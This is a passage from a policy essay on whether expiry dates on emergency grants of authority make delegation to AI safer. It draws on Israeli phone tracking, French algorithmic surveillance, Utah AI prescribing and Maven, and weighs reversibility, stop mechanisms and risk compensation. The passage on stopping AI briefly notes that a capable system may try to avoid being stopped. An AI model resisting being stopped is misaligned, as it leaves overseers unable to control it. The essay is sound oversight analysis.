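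In December 2020, the Knesset missed a budget deadline and was automatically dissolved. Under Israel's basic laws, a law due to expire around an election stays in force until the new Knesset has sat for three months. The rule keeps useful laws from lapsing while nobody can renew them, but here it extended a surveillance power without a vote. Anyone who writes an end date into a grid law should check whether another law can postpone it.

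#### How well it worked

The State Comptroller of Israel's *Use of Security Service's Tech Capability to Assist with Epidemiological Studies* reports that the Shin Bet had identified almost 500,000 contacts by early August 2020. About 3.5 percent of them tested positive, compared with about 24 percent of the contacts found by questioning patients. The comparison probably favors questioning, because patients name their families, who are more likely to catch the virus. Excluding relatives and duplicates, the health ministry put the Shin Bet's figure at 7.3 percent in the second round. The agency also found almost 30 percent of all confirmed patients, which is a real contribution, but it sent a very large number of healthy people into quarantine.

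In March 2021 Israel's Supreme Court restricted COVID-19 mobile phone tracking to patients who refused to cooperate with investigators. Six of the seven judges agreed, according to *The legality of using surveillance technology*, from Israel's mission in Geneva. The court feared that the temporary measure was slowly becoming permanent, Lubell (2021) reported in *Israeli Supreme Court bans unlimited COVID-19 mobile phone tracking*. The law lapsed in July 2021.

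#### Five more days

When the Omicron variant appeared in late November 2021, the government revived the tracking through five-day emergency regulations. They covered only confirmed or suspected Omicron carriers and allowed tracking of seven days of movements instead of 14, but they removed the threshold of 200 cases a day. Civil rights groups argued in court that the government needed the Knesset's approval first. The judges rejected the petition, partly because the regulations would expire so soon and applied to so few people.

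That ruling is the most direct evidence for the critics' claim in the Israeli case. The short term made the grant easier to approve, though for judges rather than legislators. The government also kept to the short term and let the regulations expire on December 2 (Associated Press, 2021). It gave professional reasons, but the Israel Democracy Institute thinks opponents from both sides of the Knesset had made it clear that a longer law would fail.

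Each time the authority to use the Tool ended, the Tool remained in place. Weeks before Omicron appeared, the government used it in a drill for a new variant. Resuming its use took days, while building a civilian system would have taken much longer.

The Tool matched phones to places and officials decided what a match meant, so it lacked the kind of discretion the grid AI would have. But so many texts went out that officials probably reviewed few of them individually, and about 40 percent proved unjustified when examined. In some cases the Tool had flagged neighbours on different floors of the same building as close contacts.

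### French cameras and the Olympics

France wrote its law on algorithmic video surveillance for the 2024 Paris Olympics, a planned event rather than an emergency. The country had known the date of the Games for years, so the law shows how an expiry date works when legislators have time to think. The software analyses pictures from cameras and drones in real time and alerts an operator when it detects certain events, such as a surge in a crowd or an abandoned bag.

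French law classes this as an experiment. The constitution allows experimental laws only for a limited purpose and time, so the end date was a legal requirement as well as a concession to critics. The bill that reached the Assemblée nationale, the lower house, set the end date at June 30, 2025. In committee, *Amendement n° CL400*, by Rudigoz, Gouffier Valente and colleagues, all from President Macron's party, changed it to December 31, 2024. Parliament settled on March 31, 2025. The law took effect in May 2023, after the Constitutional Council approved it with reservations (Conseil constitutionnel, *Décision n° 2023-850 DC du 17 mai 2023*, 2023).

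It was supporters of the cameras who shortened the term, evidently because they thought an earlier end date would make the law easier to defend. The bill might have passed without the change, though, and a governing party that offers a shorter trial may already expect to ask for another.

| Bill | New end date sought | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Transport security, 2025 | End of 2027 | Never took effect |
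| 2030 Winter Olympics, 2025–26 | December 31, 2027 | Passed |
| Public order (RIPOST), 2026 | December 31, 2030 | Passed, after a committee had deleted it |

Supporters of the first extension argued that the security services of the Paris metro and the national railway had started using the software only in spring 2024 and needed more time to learn from it. Parliament approved the extension, but in April 2025 the Constitutional Council struck it out because it had too little to do with the rest of the bill. Opponents of the cameras had failed to stop the extension, but this procedural ruling did, and the permission lapsed.

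The next attempt came in the bill for the 2030 Winter Olympics in the French Alps, which revived a permission from an earlier Olympics. In December 2025 the rapporteur, the member who steers a bill through committee, told the law committee of the Assemblée nationale that the first trial had been too short. The rapporteur added that an experiment shouldn't go on forever, and that the new term would end before the 2030 Games began. The permission would expire two years too early to be used at the event.

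Opponents on both the right and the left tried to shorten or remove the extension. *Amendement n° CL45* (Guitton, Bordes and colleagues, 2025), from the far-right National Rally, proposed ending the trial a year sooner. *Amendement n° CL44* (Guitton and colleagues) proposed confining it to the Games themselves, from February 1 to 17, 2030. *Amendement n° CL7* (Allemand, Saulignac and colleagues, 2025), from the Socialists, proposed deleting the extension. All three amendments failed, and the Senate approved the final text on February 5, 2026.

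#### Longer and wider

By May 20, less than four months later, the Senate was debating the next extension, which was part of RIPOST, a public order bill. The relevant article in the Sénat's *Projet de loi visant à offrir des réponses immédiates* (2026) would both prolong and widen the experiment. The experiment had mainly covered sporting, cultural and recreational events. The government now also wanted to use it in places open to the public that face a serious risk, either permanently or because of exceptional circumstances. Where the risk came from exceptional circumstances, each authorisation would last up to three months and be renewable.

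The law committee of the Assemblée nationale voted in June to delete the article, adopting amendments from the left. In one of these, *Amendement n° CL318* (2026), Vicot, Saulignac and colleagues argued that evaluations had shown the cameras to be ineffective. The government restored the article in July with an amendment in the full Assemblée, where the Greens tried and failed to keep the 2027 date. The Constitutional Council upheld most of the law on August 14, according to RTL's *Une "intransigeance avec la délinquance"* (2026). *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026), by La Quadrature du Net, a digital-rights group that opposed the bill, lists algorithmic video among the measures that passed.

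The permission was originally for 22 months and a planned event, but it will now last until the end of 2030, with a gap in the middle. It now also has something like an emergency trigger, since "exceptional circumstances" can include an unplanned crisis.

Temporary permissions are also spreading. In January 2026 a committee adopted *Amendement n° CL28* (Midy, 2026), which would let software look for theft in shops until the end of 2031. A report to the Assemblée nationale presented the bill as a continuation of France's Olympics experiment, which became a precedent before there was agreement on whether it had worked.

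The camera trial produced little evidence, and supporters could argue for extending it on the grounds that the term had been too short. Opponents had no comparable argument for stopping, since a lack of evidence doesn't show that the cameras failed. Under a conditional sunset, weak evidence would instead count against renewal.

### French intelligence algorithms

France had already tried a similar experiment with a more secretive system. A July 2015 law let the intelligence services run software on telecom networks to search connection data (the record of who contacted what, and when) for signs of a terrorist threat. The permission was due to end on December 31, 2018.

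In 2017 the French Parliament extended the algorithms' temporary permission by two years. According to the Sénat, the intelligence services had needed two years to set the algorithms up so that they produced useful results, and few enough of them to examine. By the end of 2020 the pandemic had delayed the debate on a new intelligence law, and the government asked for 12 more months. The Assemblée nationale reduced this to seven, setting July 31, 2021 as the new date. On July 30, the president signed a law that made the permission permanent and let the algorithms analyse web addresses too.

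Both reasons for delay were plausible, but neither concerned whether the algorithms caught terrorists. The national privacy regulator considered the algorithms a particularly serious intrusion. Six years into the experiment, it said it had been unable to analyse their proportionality, as La Quadrature du Net (2021), which opposed the law, pointed out.

Parliament did at least use the date to bargain. It gave the government seven months instead of 12, which forced a debate on the whole intelligence law in 2021. But the system was already running by then, and the debate was about the terms for keeping it.

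Setting up an automated system can take much of the time a temporary permission allows. The 2015 law allowed the algorithms for about 41 months, and preparation took about 24 of them. The Olympic law allowed 22 months, and the transport operators had about 12 left when their cameras started. If the grid AI took 60 days to connect, a 90-day term would leave one month of evidence, and the minister would have a legitimate reason to ask for an extension. Starting the term when the system first runs, rather than when the law passes, would remove that reason, but it would also let a slow operator delay the expiry.

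### Prescriptions in Utah

The Utah permission is the closest to real delegation to AI but the furthest from a crisis. In January 2026 the state announced that an AI system from the company Doctronic could renew prescriptions for people with chronic conditions such as diabetes. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) describes this as the first state programme in the US to let an AI legally take part in such a decision.

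Utah law lets the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy sign agreements that relax particular rules for a company. Officials decide each case, and the legislature did not vote on the agreement with Doctronic. That agreement, published by the Utah Department of Commerce (2026), runs for 12 months from signing. Drug Topics (2026) put the signing in late 2025, so the first term was due to end around the end of 2026. Zach Boyd, the office's director, told Fierce Healthcare, in *Utah tests AI for routine medication refills through regulatory relief program*, that the department "draws and redraws those lines all the time", referring to who may do what in medicine.

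The arrangement makes approvals easy because the officials who sign an agreement don't have to win a public vote. On April 20, 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board signed a letter recommending that the pilot be suspended, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* (2026). The Utah Department of Commerce replied the next day in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), and the pilot continued.

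In October Utah approved a second company, Nolla Health, whose AI can issue new prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) describes three stages of physician review. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients and reviews the decisions afterwards for patients 101 to 500. After that, physicians check only a weekly sample.

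Human control over the Nolla system weakens on a timetable, while the permission itself stays the same. The loosening runs opposite to Ackerman's escalator, and it's sensible if the early patients give enough evidence, but for rare errors they may not. Suppose that the AI makes a dangerous mistake with one patient in 500. The chance that at least one such mistake occurs among the first n patients is

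1 − (1 − 1/500)ⁿ

The chance that physicians would have met the problem is 18 percent after the first 100 patients, when they stop approving prescriptions in advance, and 63 percent after the first 500, when they move to weekly samples. The state has also limited the damage by letting the AI choose only from a short list of creams and other topical treatments, and a mistake with an acne cream is rarely fatal. A grid AI that moved through the same stages after 500 switching decisions could finish its closely supervised period within two days, since it makes a plan every five minutes.

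### AI in a crisis without a grant

In the war on Iran that began on February 28, 2026, the US military used Maven, a Palantir system that uses AI to help identify and select targets. Newsweek, in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), reported that Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. That is about one every minute and a half, although many officers may have shared the work.

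There is no public sign that Congress or the president gave Maven any special authority. The Pentagon started the project in 2017 and later bought the software through defence contracts. Commanders already had the power to choose targets, and they used Maven to exercise it. According to The Next Web, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, whose Claude model reportedly ran inside the system, said in June that a human makes the final decision. If so, nobody had formally delegated anything. That does not settle how much those humans relied on the system, which an expiry date on emergency grants could not have affected.

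Israel, France and Utah granted their permissions because existing law blocked what they wanted to do. The Shin Bet's statute limited it to security work, French law did not allow software to analyse public cameras in this way, and Utah reserves prescribing for licensed professionals. A government doesn't need such a grant if an official already holds the power and the law doesn't specify which tools the official may use. The operator in the ice storm may well have a legal duty to cut off districts when supply runs short. In that case it could buy the AI, connect it and let it draw up the plans, with a controller clicking to approve, and parliament would never consider the 90-day law.

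Officials also sometimes ignore the rule. The Shin Bet started tracking patients before anyone had authorised it. In December 2025, while the French permission had lapsed, a deputy in the Assemblée nationale said that some towns were already using algorithmic video illegally (*Deuxième séance du mercredi 17 décembre 2025*, 2025). Neither case is the open illegality that Gross proposed, because nobody publicly admitted breaking the law.

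Expiry dates can raise or lower AI use only where that use needs a special grant. Suppose a country uses AI in ten crises and needs a grant in three. If expiry dates doubled the number of grants, total use would rise from ten to 13. If parliament banned the grants, seven uses would remain, and officials would have a reason to redesign the other three as ordinary purchases. Nobody has counted the real proportions. But since most AI in emergency offices is bought for advice, planning and communications, the share that needs a grant is probably small today, and would grow if governments wanted AI to act without a person's approval.

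| System | Purpose | First end date | Extension | Wider use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israeli phone tracking | Find Covid contacts | April 30, 2020, for the cabinet decision | Two laws in July 2020, then automatic extension to July 2021 | Five days for Omicron, with no minimum number of cases |
| French algorithmic video | Spot dangers at large events | March 31, 2025 | To the end of 2027, then the end of 2030 | Public places at serious risk |
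| French intelligence algorithms | Spot terrorist threats | December 31, 2018 | Twice, then permanent in 2021 | Web addresses |
| Utah prescriptions | Renew routine medicines | 12 months from late 2025 | First term only just ending | New acne prescriptions, by a second company |
| Maven | Help select military targets | None | None needed | No special limits to widen |

In both French cases, the government asked to extend the power and widen its use in the same bill, so the vote meant to check the power became an opportunity to expand it. Of the five powers, only the Israeli tracking ended. The body that held it had not wanted the work, a better method was available, and judges kept returning to the case while the government's renewals went through. In France, the police wanted their cameras and the intelligence services wanted their algorithms. If an AI ran a grid well for one winter, an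 operator, a supplier and a minister would all want to keep it, so the French cases are probably a better guide.

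## Whether the power to take authority back makes AI delegation safer

The French cases suggest that governments and suppliers will try to keep an AI system they like, which weakens any expiry date, though a weak one may still be better than none. Whether reversible grants make delegation to AI safer depends on how much less damage a bad grant does when someone can end it, and on how many more bad grants a legislature approves because it expects to be able to end them.

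### The case for authority that people can take back

Suppose the grid AI has a flaw that makes it cut off the same few poor districts every night. A 90-day law that actually lapses would end the cutoffs on day 90 even if nobody had noticed them, whereas a permanent law would let the damage grow until someone noticed the pattern, proved it and persuaded parliament to repeal the law. Expiry dates help most with harms like this one, which are easy to miss and add up over time.

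*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI systems that write, defend and test software, ranks reversibility as the most important criterion for deciding how far to automate an action, because it "converts an error into a cost". The other criteria are how bad a mistake would be, how much time there is for review, whether an independent check exists and whether an attacker could manipulate the system. In a crisis, time for review may be the hardest of these to secure. If the grid needs a new plan every five minutes and a controller takes 20 minutes to check one, nobody can approve each plan. Parliament then has to choose between an AI that acts without approval and no AI. If it chooses the AI, the power to end the AI's authority is one of the few controls left.

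Bhatia and Neuman (2026), in *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, apply the same idea to single actions. They point out that software can check with certainty whether an AI agent stayed within its budget, but can only estimate how likely an action is to be what the user wanted. The agent would act only if that estimate met a threshold, which would depend mainly on how hard the action is to undo.

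They give no formula, but a simple one shows how this could work. Let s be the estimated chance that the action is what the user wants, H the damage if it isn't, and c the cost of stopping to ask. The agent should act without asking if

(1 − s) × H < c

So s must be greater than 1 − c/H. Suppose asking does 1 unit of damage. If wrongly turning off some street lights does 10 units, the grid AI needs to be more than 90 percent confident to act without asking. If wrongly cutting off a nursing home does 1,000 units, it needs to be more than 99.9 percent confident.

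This saves time only if agents can undo most of what they do. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that only 0.8 percent of the actions of agents running on the company's models, such as emailing a customer, appeared irreversible. But the draft ratings in *Can You Undo It?* put 115 of the 203 tools that change something in the least reversible class. Both figures can be right, because agents may use those tools rarely and spend much of their time only reading information. Nearly half of the actions Anthropic counted were in software engineering, where undoing a change is unusually easy. Even at 0.8 percent, a grid AI that made a plan every five minutes for 90 days would make about 207 irreversible plans.

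Being able to withdraw a system's authority also lets people learn from using it. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) proposes treating permission to run a high-risk AI as a continuing state that regulators can suspend after a serious incident, when the supporting evidence turns out to be wrong, or when the system changes beyond what they approved. In *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) proposed a sunset clause for public-sector AI, with an evaluation after perhaps three years. *The urban right to AI* (2026) proposes similar terms for city contracts, including a schedule for reapproving the system and conditions for pausing it or rolling it back. Contract terms could cover AI that officials buy as ordinary software, which an expiry date in an emergency law would miss.

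Some evidence suggests that people loosen their control sensibly as they learn. New users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, let it run without approving each action in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40 percent. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of its turns compared with 5 percent for new users, so they seem to have switched from approving every action to watching and stepping in when needed. However, people who distrusted the agent had probably stopped using it long before session 750, so the experienced group may be unusually trusting. The findings may also not apply to emergency grants, because a parliament needs a majority to take authority back and can't do so as quickly as a programmer can interrupt an agent.

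### Stopping an AI in practice

A power to revoke makes delegation safer only if someone is able and willing to use it in time. Perez (2026) argues in *The Law of Stop* that stopping a machine is an institutional practice, and that lawmakers treat it too much like pressing a red button. In February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator near Boston and his shirt caught in the steps. He died ten days later. Passengers had gone past him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, which anyone was allowed to press.

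AI agents are harder to stop than escalators because several organisations may each control part of the system, stopping it in one place may leave it running in another, and a capable system may try to avoid being stopped.

Perez used two language models to classify reports of AI harm and found that nobody had stopped the system in about 80 percent of 1,213 incidents. People mostly lacked the technical means to stop it in cases of physical harm or AI agents, and the legal authority in cases of informational, economic or societal harm. The 80 percent probably overstates the problem, because some harms are over before anyone can act, and a collection of harmful incidents leaves out the systems that people stopped in time.

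Few laws fill these gaps. Perez surveyed 40 AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven have binding requirements about stopping, and none fully explains how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when the system may start again. The EU's AI Act requires that people be able to halt a high-risk system "in a safe state". A safe state is hard to find for the grid AI, because somebody still has to decide every few minutes which districts get power.

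In June 2026, citing national security, the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreigners from using two of its most capable models. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. It restored access in stages, finishing on July 1, after training a filter to block a known way around the models' safeguards. The government had relied on export controls, since no American law sets out who may stop an AI system.

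Rules for restarting also make people more willing to stop a system. Without them in the grid law, a controller who suspects a fault on day 12 may hesitate to stop the AI, because it might stay off for the rest of the winter. If the AI can return after a 24-hour check, the controller has much less reason to hesitate.

### Cheap recovery and weaker checks

Bhatia and Neuman want an AI agent's permissions to depend on how reversible its actions are, but they warn that easy recovery could encourage developers to take more risks. Frequent requests for confirmation tire users, so developers want to ask less often. If software can cancel a mistaken payment automatically, a developer may let the agent act on a less certain guess. Economists call this moral hazard, because the developer benefits from a smoother product while others bear the consequences of many of the mistakes.

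Under the confidence formula, if a new undo feature cuts a mistake's damage from 1,000 units to 10, the required confidence falls from 99.9 to 90 percent. An agent acting at that limit would make 100 times as many mistakes, each doing a hundredth of the damage. The user would save time but be no safer, because the expected damage per action would still be 1 unit.

That is a fair trade if the feature works as well as the developer thinks. But if one mistake in 100 can't be undone and still does 1,000 units of damage, the average mistake does 19.9 units, and the expected damage per action is about 2 units, twice what the developer intended.

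Companies already promote undo features as a reason to delegate more. Anthropic's *Enabling Claude Code to work more autonomously* announced checkpoints, which save the state of a user's code before each change the agent makes, and said they would let users pursue "more ambitious and wide-scale tasks". Checkpoints cover the agent's file edits but not the terminal commands it runs, so a user who relied on them completely would overestimate what they can undo. But a product announcement can't show that people with checkpoints delegate more.

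Bhatia and Neuman acknowledge that they have not measured the effect and that researchers still dispute it in safety engineering, where the idea comes from. They think automatic recovery is necessary despite the risk, and they propose keeping a permanent record of each rollback and counting it against the agent that caused the mistake, much as aviation records near misses. A grid law could similarly require the operator to report every override and emergency stop before parliament votes on renewal, including those that prevented harm entirely.

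### Seat belts and careless driving

The best-known research on risk compensation is about cars. Peltzman (1975), in *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, found that drivers took somewhat more risk after the United States began to regulate car safety in 1966. By his account, the rules led to more accidents but less harmful ones, so the number of driver deaths did not change. He never opposed seat belts. In the interview *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up* (Peltzman and Strong), he called the study "a primitive piece of work" and said that his critics accept the basic theory but dispute the size of the effect.

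Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, cited studies in which seat belts and safer designs substantially reduced deaths among car occupants. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found that drivers took somewhat more risk, but that the engineering benefits were far larger.

Cohen and Einav, in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, used data from every US state between 1983 and 1997. If seat belts make drivers careless, more pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists should die as more drivers wear them, since belts can't protect people outside the car. Cohen and Einav found no significant increase in these deaths. They explained that some earlier studies had found one because people are more likely to wear a belt when driving is dangerous, which can make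 belts appear to cause the deaths.

Lauenroth defended expiry dates with the same kind of reasoning, since legislators tend to add them to laws that already worry them.

According to *An exploration of the offset hypothesis using disaggregate data*, most tests have found some risk compensation, but they relied on totals for countries, states, counties or cities instead of data on individual drivers. A later study of Israeli police records, *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?*, describes the research as still mixed. It cites one study in which helmets made no difference to cyclists' speed and another in which men rode faster when they wore one.

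On balance, people seem to take more risks in some settings when a safeguard protects them, though often not enough to cancel its benefit. This is only mildly reassuring about expiry dates, because a careless driver may die in the crash, while a member of parliament who votes carelessly probably lives in a district that still has electricity. Expiry dates are also a weaker safeguard than seat belts. Laboratory evidence cited by Cohen and Einav suggests that seat belts can prevent 40 to 50 percent of deaths among front-seat passengers in accidents. An expiry date that ends one bad grant in five shortens the average bad grant by only 18 percent, so a much smaller change in behaviour could cancel the benefit.

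*AI Safety* (2024), a philosophy paper, describes an even worse possibility. A safeguard that only postpones an AI's first serious failure until the AI is more powerful could do more harm than good, just as chalk on a climber's hands helps her get higher before she slips, so she falls further. For example, after several good winters under 90-day grants, parliament might put the AI in charge of gas and water too, and its first serious failure would then affect all three. The argument assumes that the failure will come and that the safeguard only delays it. But an expiry date does more than delay a failure if parliament uses the regular chances it provides to reduce the AI's role.

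### When a safeguard wins approval for a flawed system

Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, makes a parallel argument about the people who check algorithms. Green compared 41 policies on human oversight with research on how people work with algorithms. Most of the research suggests that people can't do what the policies expect of them. They often accept the algorithm's mistakes, and when they overrule it they tend to make the result worse. Green argues that the policies therefore create a "false sense of security" that helps agencies adopt flawed systems.

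In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use a computer-generated risk score in sentencing as long as they also used their own discretion. Green thinks this makes no sense, because there is no reason to use a score that never changes a sentence, and if it does change one, the court's doubts about its accuracy still apply. Oversight rules can also shift blame to junior staff. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy investigators, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time.

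Much of this could apply to expiry dates. Promising that the grid AI's authority will end in 90 days answers an objection in the same way as promising that a controller will check it, and neither makes the AI better at rationing electricity. In the forecasting experiments, giving people a tiny amount of control over an algorithm greatly increased their use of it, which supports the idea that a weak safeguard can win people over. But most of Green's evidence is about whether oversight works. The claim that oversight rules lead governments to adopt more bad systems rests more on cases like the one in Wisconsin, and nobody has counted the additional systems.

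Expiry dates also have an advantage over human oversight because they don't depend on anyone spotting a mistake. A tired controller can miss a bad plan, but the AI's authority still ends on day 90 unless parliament renews it. Human error becomes a risk again at the renewal vote, when legislators have to judge how well the AI did.

Green would require an agency to justify an algorithm in writing, show evidence that people can oversee it, and win public or legislative approval before using it. This process is too slow for the middle of an ice storm, but parliament could complete it the summer before. Legislators would still have reason to add an expiry date because, as Gersen points out, they know least at the start.

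### What an expiry date can undo

An expiry date ends the power to make future decisions but does not undo past ones. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) makes a similar distinction for AI agents. The system's designer decides whether a person must approve an action, but whether anyone can undo it depends on the action itself.

Under the definition in *Can You Undo It?*, things can be restored exactly only if there is a full record of the earlier state, the person or agent can restore it without help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. A power cut fails the last requirement almost at once, because shops throw away food and families leave cold homes.

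Restoring an earlier state can also do damage. When the researchers restored a saved copy of a file, they erased changes that someone else had made after the copy was saved. Similarly, controllers who went back to the pre-storm switching plan could send power through lines that had since failed.

*When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) reviewed 63 public documents about AI agents, including research papers and manuals. Forty clearly showed how agents use tools, but only two clearly showed how to recover from a mistake, and one showed how the people affected could challenge an action. This doesn't prove that recovery systems are missing, because companies may have systems they don't describe publicly.

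Taking authority back mid-task can cause harm. In an example from Bhatia and Neuman, an AI agent pays a holding deposit on a flat. The letting agency's agent then demands far too much personal data, so a security program correctly stops the process. The user loses the deposit and gets an error message. The grid AI could likewise lose its authority while moving power from one district to another, leaving both without power. Bhatia and Neuman would attach a remedy to each permission in advance and, if no remedy existed, would have the system ask the user before stopping. The grid law could require the operator to finish or safely reverse any switching under way before the handover.

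People may also go on relying on the AI after its legal authority ends. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews research suggesting that long use of automation erodes the skills and awareness people need to take over. After a winter with the grid AI, the operator may also have given some controllers other jobs, and hospitals may have planned around the AI's schedules. If the controllers then ask the AI what to do and follow its advice, it will still be making the decisions in practice. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that organisations train their staff, rotate them and keep their skills in use, which would have to begin well before day 90.

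### How many more bad grants would cancel the gain

The numbers in the approval model make it possible to compare the benefit of an expiry date with the harm from additional grants. A bad permanent grant lasts 60 months, and an expiry date that works one time in five cuts the average to 49.2 months. If every bad grant does the same damage each month, the total damage depends on the number of bad grants multiplied by how long they last. The benefit of the expiry date is gone when the number of bad grants has risen by a factor of

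60 / 49.2 = 1.22

The benefit of making grants temporary disappears if the number of bad grants rises by about 22 percent. For example, eleven bad temporary grants do slightly more damage (541 months in total) than nine bad permanent ones (540 months). If the expiry date always works, a bad grant lasts only six months, and it would take ten times as many to cancel the benefit.

| Chance that a bad grant lapses | Average length in months | Bad grants needed to cancel the gain | Same, if each bad grant also does immediate damage |
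|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 49.2 | 22% more | 17% more |
| 50% | 33 | 82% more | 56% more |
| 80% | 16.8 | 3.6 times as many | 2.4 times as many |
| 100% | 6 | 10 times as many | 3.6 times as many |

The last column adds the one-off loss of 30 units from the earlier calculation to the damage of 2 units a month. Including that loss changes the total most when the expiry date is perfectly reliable.

Like the approval model, the calculation assumes that nobody repeals a permanent grant. If parliament repealed bad permanent grants as reliably as expiry dates end temporary ones, any rise in bad grants would make things worse.

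Another assumption is that temporary grants are no broader than permanent ones. If legislators let the AI do more because its authority will expire, a smaller rise in the number of bad grants would cancel the gain from the unreliable expiry date. Ten percent more bad grants would be enough if each did 11 percent more damage a month.

Bad grants may rise by 22 percent even if total grants rise much less, because the additional grants are the ones legislators had doubts about. In the earlier example with nine proposals, parliament approved two as permanent grants, and seven when it believed expiry dates always work. The total grew by a factor of 3.5, but the expected number of bad grants grew by a factor of more than nine, from 0.3 to 2.8. A researcher who counted only total grants would greatly underestimate the additional risk.

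If expiry dates always work, as parliament believed, the seven temporary grants cause an expected 16.8 months of harm, slightly less than the 18 months from the two permanent ones. The expected number of good grants also rises from 1.7 to 4.2, a benefit not counted in the break-even figures. If the dates work only one time in five, the same seven grants cause about 138 months of harm.
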